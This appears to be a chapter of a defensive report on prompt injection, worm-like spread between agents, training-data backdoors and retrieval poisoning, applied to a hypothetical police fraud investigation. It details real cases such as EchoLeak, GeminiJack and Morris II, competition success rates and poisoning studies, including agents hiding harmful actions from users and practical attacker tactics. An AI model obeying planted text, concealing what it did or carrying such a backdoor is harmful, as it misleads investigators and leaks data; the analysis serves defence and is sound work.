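Milanov and Khlaaf write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate. They stopped once their code ran, without trying to take over the rest of the machine or break out of a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach). They argue that sandboxes can't be relied on and cite two known flaws in Claude Code's own, but they didn't test this claim. They also don't report results for the stricter modes in which a person approves every command. They expect people to tire of the requests and approve them without checking, which is plausible,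 but the demonstration provides no evidence for it. The AI Now Institute advises against using agents in national security at all, a recommendation that goes much further than its experiment.

Forensic examination and malware analysis resemble the task Milanov and Khlaaf chose. In each, the agent receives files that an adversary may have prepared, along with tools to open, unpack or run them. A suggestion to run a program doesn't look out of place, because running programs can be part of the job. Malware analysts often run a sample to see what it does. Ge's test of whether a tool call exceeds the agent's authority may also miss the attack, because a security review can legitimately include running a security checker.

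Malware analysts and forensic examiners take more precautions than a developer who checks a popular library. Analysts assume that a sample is hostile and isolate the machine they run it on, and examiners normally work on copies of the evidence. These precautions only help if the agent is confined to the isolated machine or the copies, but an agent is more useful to an examiner when it can also reach the case files and other machines.

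Nakajima's forensic agent had administrator rights, and it ran the attacker's commands on the Windows computer it was examining, then on a Linux machine connected to the same system. In a further demonstration, it sent data to a server the attacker controlled. The attacker could therefore get into the investigators' network through the computer under investigation. Nakajima didn't measure how often this worked. He found a fairly simple remedy, which was to give the agent Velociraptor's investigator role. That role can collect most evidence but can't run arbitrary commands.

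The fraud unit's agent can't run programs, which limits what the director can make it do. He could still use planted text to make it ask another force about an honest competitor. The agent is allowed to send routine requests like this without approval, and the request would make the other force wonder what the competitor had done. A request for bank records would go to the detective first, but she would read the agent's explanation for the request, which the planted text could also have shaped.

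The unit might later give the agent more tools. Suppose the container firm kept its accounts in its own program, and officers find that program on a seized laptop with a page of instructions. The quickest way to read the accounts is to let the agent run the program. The unit would then be doing roughly what Milanov and Khlaaf did, with code written by a suspect.

### A leak

An agent can leak data even when it has no tool for sending anything. Researchers at the security company Aim found a flaw that made this possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that PoliceAI plans to explore in its first year. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the data moved.

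1. An outsider sends an email to an employee, who doesn't have to open it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, which puts the attacker's text and the confidential data in the same context window.
3. Following the attacker's text, the model writes an answer that includes the web address of a picture, with confidential data inside the address.
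4. The program that displays the answer tries to load the picture. To do so, it sends the whole address, data included, to the attacker's server.

The employee would see at most a broken picture. Nobody clicked on anything, and Copilot never sent a message.

Microsoft had defences at several of these steps. Its classifier for planted instructions missed the email because the researchers had phrased it as a request to a human colleague. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not catch links written in one particular way. Copilot's display would load pictures only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch material from other sites on request. The researchers also used the email to tell Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have had no sign of where the problem came from. The same trick would help someone who wanted to corrupt a police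 summary.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it on 11 June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded pictures and that style of link from outside content.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here means a real product, not a real victim. "First" also needs qualification, because Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says that a dozen products had already had similar leaks, although in the version he describes the victim has to click a link.

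The security company Noma found a comparable flaw, GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for large organisations. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes the attack. An attacker shares a document about, say, budgets, which nobody has to open. When any employee later asks Gemini about budgets, Gemini retrieves the document and follows the instructions in it, which might tell it to collect every file containing the word "confidential". The employee receives the budget information, and the attacker receives the files.

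The attacker didn't need to know who would ask, because a single document could affect anyone who searched for its subject. Gemini Enterprise could also search an organisation's email, calendars and documents together, so a successful attacker could collect a lot of data.

Google confirmed Noma's account and had fixed the flaw by December 2025. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports that Google separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, its tool for building search systems. The fix took around half a year from Noma's report, which SecurityWeek dates to May and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* dates to June. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classes GeminiJack as a hazard rather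 than an incident because nobody had reported any harm.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an agent can be made to leak data if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker needs all three because he must have data to steal, a way to give the agent instructions, and a channel to send the data out.

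Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attack on an agent with this combination would very probably succeed. That is too pessimistic for crude attacks on current models, but the condition is still useful for judging what a successful attack can reach, even if few succeed. He adds that companies have usually fixed leaks by closing the outward channel, but can't do this for customers who combine tools themselves. A police force that builds an agent from a commercial model, its own case database and a web reader is such a customer.

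The fraud unit's agent meets all of Willison's conditions. It can search the case database, it reads text that suspects wrote, and it can send information out. Its requests to other agencies go only to official recipients, so they are of little use to the director. The web reader suits him much better because opening a page sends its address to whoever runs the site, just as loading the picture did in EchoLeak. Planted text on the director's website could lead the agent to look up the old complaint and then open a second page on the same site, with the complainant's name in the address. The director could then find the name in his own server's records.

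The unit might easily miss this, because a web reader seems to only take information in. If the unit noticed and closed the channel, the complainant would be safe, but the director could still get himself left out of the report.

### From one agent to another

Planted text can also spread between agents, because one agent's output is often another's input. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an early laboratory example, Morris II, which they describe in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. Morris II is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It spreads as ordinary text among email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve them when drafting new ones.

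The attacker's email contains instructions for the assistant to copy the email's text into whatever it writes and to do something harmful, such as adding confidential details. The assistant stores the email, retrieves it while drafting a message to someone else, and includes both the text and the details. The recipient's assistant stores that message and repeats the process.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) summarises the updated results. The researchers used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. In one set-up, about one in five messages from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. When the researchers passed the text through a chain of 20 assistants, it kept copying itself and doing its harm almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but success fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The peer-reviewed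 version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days.

These figures show that the mechanism works, but not how fast such a worm would spread today. The models are from 2024, and the researchers built the email programs themselves. In some set-ups, a person had to send the draft. The stolen details also went to the next people in the chain and not necessarily back to the attacker, so Morris II exposes secrets more reliably than it delivers them to the attacker.

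*AgentWorm* (2026) tested an attack on software closer to what people actually use. The targets were unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an agent program that can run commands and exchange messages with other agents, on an isolated network. According to Matsuoka, a single message could make an agent write planted text into the file it reads every time it starts, then pass the text on to other agents it met. The full attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. When the researchers blocked the harmful command but not the messages, an agent could still infect others without doing any visible damage. A sandbox that kept the agents from changing their startup files stopped the worm completely.

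A worm grows if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. Matsuoka points out that an organisation can stay below this threshold internally and still be part of an outbreak. Suppose there are two groups of agents. Let *a* and *d* be the average number of new infections that an infected agent causes within its own group, in the first and second group respectively, and let *b* and *c* be the averages from one group to the other in each direction. After a few rounds, the number of new infections grows by a steady factor per round:

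ρ = ½ [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

If *a* and *d* are both 0.5, the worm would soon die out in either group alone. But if *b* and *c* are both 0.6, ρ is 1.1, and the worm grows by 10% per round across the two groups. Matsuoka's example, which also uses invented numbers, gives a ρ of 1.092. This falls to 0.381 when the agents are better isolated from outsiders and have less freedom to store what they receive.

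The fraud unit and the tax authority could become two such groups if both used agents for routine requests. Suppose the unit's agent requests the maintenance company's filings and, in the request, quotes planted text from a seized email. The tax authority's agent would never have opened a suspect's email, but it has to read requests from the police. The director's text would then reach it under the name of a police force, and the agent might well give it more weight than anything on his website.

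## How often do injections succeed against current models?

The best current models rarely follow any single piece of planted text, but published success rates range from 0% to well over 50%, sometimes for the same model. Much of that variation comes from differences in test methods, so a police force needs to know what a rate measures before relying on it.

### What a success rate counts

To measure an attack success rate, testers give an agent an ordinary task, put an attacker's text in the material it will read, and check whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. They repeat this many times and divide the successes by the attempts.

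The result depends heavily on how hard the attackers worked. AgentDojo, a test that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, has 97 everyday tasks, such as handling email and making bank transfers, and 629 test cases that combine a task with an attack. In January 2025 the US standards institute, NIST, published an agent-hijacking test that its AI Safety Institute had run with AgentDojo. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists then wrote new attacks for that model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same in both cases. Defences can look better than they are for the same reason: attackers who adapted to them easily bypassed some that had reported a 0% success rate, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect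 Prompt Injections?*

More tries also raise the rate. When NIST's testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate went from 57% to 80%.

Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

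Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose an agent forwards a confidential file to an attacker and then tells the user, who can react. AgentDojo would count this as a success because it doesn't check whether the agent conceals the attack. Newer tests also cover coding agents and agents that operate a screen, which AgentDojo leaves out.

### The 2026 competition

The best public evidence comes from a competition whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with help from the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models.

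The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wins if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The director of the maintenance company has a similar aim, because he wants the fraud unit's agent to pass over his invoices.

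In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final answer hid it from the user. Some scenarios had a further requirement, such as a false explanation for the action.

By this measure, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. Every model failed at least sometimes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 8.5% of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 0.5%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 1.3% and 1.0% for Anthropic's smaller models Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Attackers succeeded more often against agents that use tools (4.82%), as the fraud unit's agent does, than against those that operate a screen (3.13%) or write code (2.51%).

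Requiring the attack to stay concealed lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment check in roughly half of those cases. When Opus 4.5 carried out the action, its answer passed less than a quarter of the time. A detective who read the agent's answers closely would therefore often have seen a sign of the attack.

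Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or about a third. The final results leave out four other scenarios, which the organisers had used in a pilot round.

An agency also can't assume that a more capable model is safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared injection success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found only a weak relationship that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on it, yet one was almost twice as vulnerable as the other. The developer's training methods seem to matter more.

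Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew which action to aim for, while a suspect would have to guess both. The organisers also turned off the filters that some companies put around their models and, for most models, the reasoning step before an answer.

That argument applies to the attackers' knowledge, but less to their skill. The rates are averages over every attempt, including those by beginners. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A specialist with months to prepare could do much better than the average entrant.

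### Attacks that carry over

A suspect may not know which model the police use. To find out how much this would hinder an attacker, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models in the competition, plus two others. Each attack had already worked somewhere, so the success rates were much higher than in the competition. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

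How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks that participants had used to break Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can't identify the police model would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant model he can buy, because attacks that work there will probably work on the police model too. Keeping the vendor's name secret gives a force only limited protection.

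Some attacks also carried over between tasks. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the situation to the model as a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A hostile service that found a similar template could reuse it with small changes against several agencies, although developers can train against a template once they know about it. Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on that developer's models for this purpose.

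### What the developers report

The models in the competition are now about a year old. Their successors resist injections better, but most of the figures for them come from the companies that sell them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which an automated attacker, GPT-Red, plants the instructions. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. But OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra against attacks of this general kind. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because its recent models get nearly perfect scores on them.

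In an outside test, Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. An attacker making 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model.

Astra's 8.5% can't be compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the earlier competition. Gemini's rate is the share of single attempts, many of them poor, that succeeded. Astra's is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries with attacks that testers had selected.

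Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and reported its results on a Gray Swan benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account, in which an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. These results are a poor basis for ranking Opus 5 against Astra, because Anthropic and OpenAI evidently used different sets of attacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the ‌passage from Anthropic gives a 20.0% chance within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's card gives 27.0%.

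Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is slightly more cautious, describing its results as similar or better on every injection test reported. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

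Police forces may not buy the strongest model, because having it read 4 million documents costs money. In October Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a large improvement, but Haiku 5.5 is still less resistant than Opus 5.5 to Gray Swan's attacks.

The safeguards around a model can matter more than the choice between two models. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's card of May 2026, reports that in tests of agents that use a web browser, Opus 4.8 followed the attacker in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but that result applies to Anthropic's own software. A police force that connects the model to its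 own web reader and case database would have to check which safeguards come with the model. Until it has checked, the rate without safeguards is the more prudent guide.

All of these are the developers' own figures, even where Gray Swan supplied the attacks, because the developers choose which tests to publish and under what conditions. They have good commercial reasons to reduce the rates, and the improvement is probably real. A near-zero score means the attacks in that test have mostly stopped working, but it is much weaker evidence that new attacks will fail.

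### How small chances add up

A suspect can put planted text in many places. If each encounter succeeds with probability *p*, and no encounter affects another, all *n* encounters fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5%, the attacker has about a 5% chance of at least one success in ten encounters and about a 63% chance in 200. His chance passes 50% at the 139th encounter. If *p* is only 0.2%, he still has a 33% chance over 200 encounters. The director could send the container firm 200 emails in a few months, and most of them would look like ordinary business correspondence.

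This calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, which is doubtful. Two agents could both fail 0.5% of the time on average if one had a 0.5% chance of failing at every task, while the other always failed at one task in 200 and never at the rest. Two hundred tries at a single task would probably defeat the first agent but have only a 0.5% chance against the second, because repetition doesn't help if the agent never fails at that task.

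Real models are somewhere between these extremes. If *p* varies from one situation to another, and E stands for the average over situations, the average chance of at least one success within a situation is

1 − E[(1 − *p*)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[*p*])ⁿ

so the simple formula overstates what repetition achieves. The published figures fit this. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last column applies the simple formula to each one-try rate. The tests differ, so the comparison works only within a row.

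| Model and test | One try | Several tries, reported | Several tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |

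The formula is fairly accurate for 10 or 15 tries but much too pessimistic for 100 or more. Dziemian and colleagues found further evidence that tries are not independent when they repeated successful attacks on the same models. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, whereas only about one in a hundred would have if success were just a matter of luck on each try. Success therefore depends mostly on whether the attacker has found a text that works.

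An attacker who learns from his failures could do better than the formula predicts, because the formula treats *p* as fixed. He can practise on a commercial copy of the model, discard what fails, and plant only what has worked. In the competition, successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Against some models, the total rose sharply after a participant found a template that worked in many scenarios.

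This kind of patience is less useful against a consumer product. Someone who plants text on a shopping site usually wants many victims quickly, and once a few of them complain, the company can block the text for everyone. The director needs to mislead only one agent about one company, and he can plant text for years before a raid with almost no effort. The police then have to keep what they seized, and the agent may reread the same emails for each new question, perhaps running on a different model each time. If the attack works, there is no customer to notice an unexpected payment and complain.

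But he also faces difficulties that the competitors didn't. They saw the agent's answer within moments and could revise their text. Once officers have seized the mail server, he can't change anything on it, and he may never learn whether his text misled the agent. His website is more useful for experiments, because he can edit it and see from his server's records when someone opened a page, but he still can't see what the agent wrote.

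Each failed injection also risks exposing the suspect, and that risk adds up over repeated attempts, as his chances of success do. Suppose the agent reports just 2% of the planted texts it reads, which is an invented figure. If the reports are independent, a suspect who plants 200 texts has a 98% chance that at least one report reaches the detective, who would then have a strong reason to search for the others. This only helps if a person reads the agent's warnings and if a successful text doesn't persuade the agent to suppress its warnings about the others.

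### What nobody has tested in public

No public test covers a classified system. Intelligence services may run older or modified models on closed networks, with tools that no outsider has seen, so a commercial system card is weak evidence of how often injections would succeed against them. Governments may know more than they publish. Dziemian and colleagues gave their full set of attacks to the UK and US institutes, which could use it to test systems that outsiders can't reach.

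No one has published a test on police evidence. The competition used emails, web pages and software projects, most of them tidy and largely invented. A fraud unit's 4 million documents include scanned receipts, half-deleted chats, slang and several languages. It's hard to say whether this would make injections more or less successful. Attacks in the competition were least successful in the coding scenarios, which the organisers had built from records of real work, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect the realism helped the models. Training data presumably contains far more real code than material from seized phones, so realism may not help as much with police evidence.

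For intelligence work, the most serious gap in these tests is attacks that change only the agent's analysis. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action, while the other two scored its answer alone. Nakajima's test of how often a forensic agent hid evidence comes closer, but his case had a clear right answer. Questions such as whether a company is a front or a government is preparing for war often have no agreed answer. Testers would have to give the same agent the same file many times, with and without the planted text, and measure whether its conclusions shifted by more than they normally vary. A detective or minister usually receives only one report, which isn't enough to reveal such a shift.

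## How can planted data corrupt an agent's model, search results or memory?

Months before the agent works on his case, the director of the maintenance company could plant material in data that a model learns from, in documents that the agent will search, or in something that the agent will turn into a note. A poisoned model has the same fault in every case until someone replaces the model. A poisoned document can do harm each time a search retrieves it, but has no effect otherwise. A poisoned note affects any later session in which the agent reads it, even if the original document is gone.

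### How a backdoor gets into a model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. Software shows the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real token slightly more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. In post-training, the developer uses smaller sets of examples and tasks to teach the model to answer questions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools. Customers can also train a finished model further on their own examples, which is one form of fine-tuning.

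A backdoor attack uses the same process:

1. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and a behaviour that should follow it.
2. He writes documents that connect the two, and puts them where the developer will collect training data.
3. Training on each document makes the behaviour slightly more likely after the trigger. The model's output hardly changes without the trigger, so it passes ordinary tests.
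4. Once the model is in use, the trigger turns up in something it reads, and the model produces the behaviour.

Developers take most of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could poison training data by buying expired web addresses that published datasets still pointed to, or by editing Wikipedia. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, as about $60.

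In earlier pretraining experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be more text than an attacker could realistically control.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

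To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token, given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents weren't enough for a successful attack.

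The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect of the poisoned documents, possibly because larger models learn more from each example.

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

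Few attackers would gain much from an agent that writes gibberish. Anthropic suggests in its account of the study that someone could put the trigger on a website to make models unusable when they read it. The director might want to do this, but a detective would notice the gibberish and wonder what on the page had caused it.

The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They didn't test whether it survives realistic post-training. Another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also says earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety training.

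### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a behaviour much more useful to an attacker, in which an agent downloads and runs the attacker's program whenever it meets a trigger. They trained three small models from scratch with up to 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, then trained them for three further stages on clean data.

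One of their triggers was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. That company's computers would normally have such paths, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything more after training. The table gives success rates after all the training, with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

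| Parameters | Company's name, one try | Company's name, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, one try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The trained agents almost never produced the command without the trigger. They did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a buyer who tested only for accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

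The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary technical prose that mentioned the link between trigger and command as a fact. Imitation conversations that demonstrated the behaviour were much less effective, with a 32-try rate of 3.2% for the company's name in the largest model. Ordinary prose is also harder for developers to filter out than imitation conversations.

However, 0.1% of the data was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 250, the trained agent never produced the command in any of the five set-ups. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts. They did only one training run for each of these smaller amounts, and even the main results varied widely between runs. For the middle-sized model and the company's name, the share of prompts that produced the command at least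 once in 32 tries ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs.

The two studies' documents also differed in length, averaging 1,680 tokens in the gibberish study and about 200 in Hu and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents therefore contained slightly more text than the 250 in the gibberish study, yet produced a far weaker backdoor. This suggests that the amount of poison needed depends heavily on what the backdoor has to do and whether it must survive post-training. The 250-document result is for one simple behaviour and can't be assumed to hold for other backdoors.

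The increase with model size is more worrying because agencies often buy models far larger than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, but didn't have the computing power to check. Extrapolating is risky because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison depends on both model size and how far training has progressed.

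### Models tuned on case files and intercepted speech

Few police forces will pretrain a model, but they may fine-tune one on their own material, as Europol set out to do with messages from EncroChat. A few hundred of a suspect's emails could be a noticeable part of a training set built from fraud cases, giving him more influence than he could have over a model trained on the whole web. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), which summarises earlier work on fine-tuning, reports that tens of poisoned examples can implant a backdoor.

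The suspect still has to get both the trigger and the behaviour into the training set. In the Llama experiment, the attacker supplied both the questions and the answers. A suspect usually writes only the emails, while an officer or contractor writes the answer the model should learn, such as "relevant to the case". The suspect could supply both parts if the force trains the model directly on raw text, as in pretraining, because he controls everything in his own documents. He could also influence the answers if another model writes them and his text misleads it.

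An attacker might also be able to poison a police or intelligence model whose training labels are all correct. Suppose an intelligence service trains a model to rank intercepted calls by importance, using its analysts' past decisions. A group that expects surveillance could use an odd phrase in hundreds of dull calls. The analysts would correctly mark those calls as unimportant, and the model might learn to treat the phrase itself as a sign that a call is unimportant. The group could then use the phrase in a call that matters. This follows from how models learn, but neither Souly's nor Hu's team tested anything like it on speech. The attack could also fail if the transcription software wrote the phrase differently each time.

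The director's best trigger would be his own company's name, which is bound to come up if anyone investigates him. Hu and colleagues found that their trigger worked just as well on file paths that hadn't appeared in the poisoned documents, so a backdoor like this wouldn't depend on one exact piece of text.

An agency that tunes a model itself, unlike a customer who buys a finished one, has the training set and can search it for odd patterns. It can also give the same case to the original and tuned models and compare their answers. Neither check helps if the fault was in the original model.

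### Poison in the search store

Changing a model is a slow and uncertain way to influence one investigation. It is much easier to plant a document that the agent will search. Ge gives a formal definition of this attack. Let K be the store of entries, q\* the question the attacker has in mind, and k\* = (e\*, c\*) the planted entry, with content c\* and an embedding e\* (the list of numbers by which the system finds it). The planted entry must satisfy

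k\* ∈ Retrieve(K ∪ {k\*}, q\*)

and thereby corrupt the agent's decision

d(q\*, Retrieve(K ∪ {k\*}, q\*))

The first line means that the system retrieves the planted entry when someone asks the question. The second is the agent's decision, based on the question and everything retrieved for it. Ge doesn't specify what counts as corrupting that decision, so a tester has to add a standard, such as whether the agent gives the answer the attacker wanted. The definition also assumes that the attacker crafts the embedding, but a suspect normally controls only the text, and the police's own software calculates the embedding from it.

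Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, supplied such a standard. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Their attacker picks M questions Qᵢ and a false answer Rᵢ for each. He then looks for a set of planted texts Γ that maximises

(1/M) Σ 𝕀[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

where D is the original collection, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of passages retrieved for the question, and 𝕀 is 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. The expression is simply the attack success rate.

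A planted passage must therefore be retrieved and then change the answer. These aims can conflict, since a passage that merely repeats the question would rank high but contain no answer. So Zou and colleagues wrote each passage in two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to change the answer. They tested the second part by giving the model that text alone and checking whether it gave the false answer.

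In the stricter test, the attacker couldn't see the collection, query the model or examine the retrieval system, and could only add five passages per question to a collection of 2,681,468. The model still gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions, while the five rival attacks tested stayed below 70%. A planted falsehood can match the subject of the question, which makes it easier to retrieve than planted instructions, which are usually about something else.

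This striking result dates from 2024, and later work gives reasons to worry both more and less. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question and still reports better results than existing attacks. According to *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a 2025 benchmark of thirteen poisoning attacks and seven defences found a wide range of systems vulnerable.

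*Confundo* (2026) notes that real systems split long documents into chunks before indexing them, and finds that existing attacks work only when documents are left whole, for instance because they are short. Splitting can separate the text that gets a passage retrieved from the text that contains the falsehood. But *Confundo* also presents an attack designed to survive chunking, so chunking makes attacks harder but is not a reliable defence.

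Some of the tests are also easier for the attacker than they look. *ToxicRAG* (2026) takes its questions from two collections of 2.7 million and 5.2 million documents, but its main experiment indexed only 115 to 200 clean passages, so the planted text had far less competition than the collections' names suggest. A separate experiment used more background documents.

Success rates can also mislead about how well defences work. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. The defences stopped some attacks but also led to the attacker's answer on questions where it hadn't appeared before. An overall success rate hides these new failures because it reflects only the net change.

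In the fraud unit's case, the director might write several false inspection reports on the containers and email them to the firm's owner. The agent retrieved forty passages on Monday, so a few false reports would be a minority even if they all ranked high. But the other documents come from a firm that lied to its investors, so they may support the false story, whereas the surrounding documents in most published tests are largely accurate.

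### Notes and tool descriptions

Suppose the fraud unit's agent finds one of the false inspection reports on Monday and writes a note that an auditor has confirmed the containers exist. On Wednesday, the agent reads this note as one of its own findings. If the note doesn't name the email it came from, neither the agent nor the detective can easily check it. Even if officers identified the email as a forgery and removed it from the search store, the note would remain.

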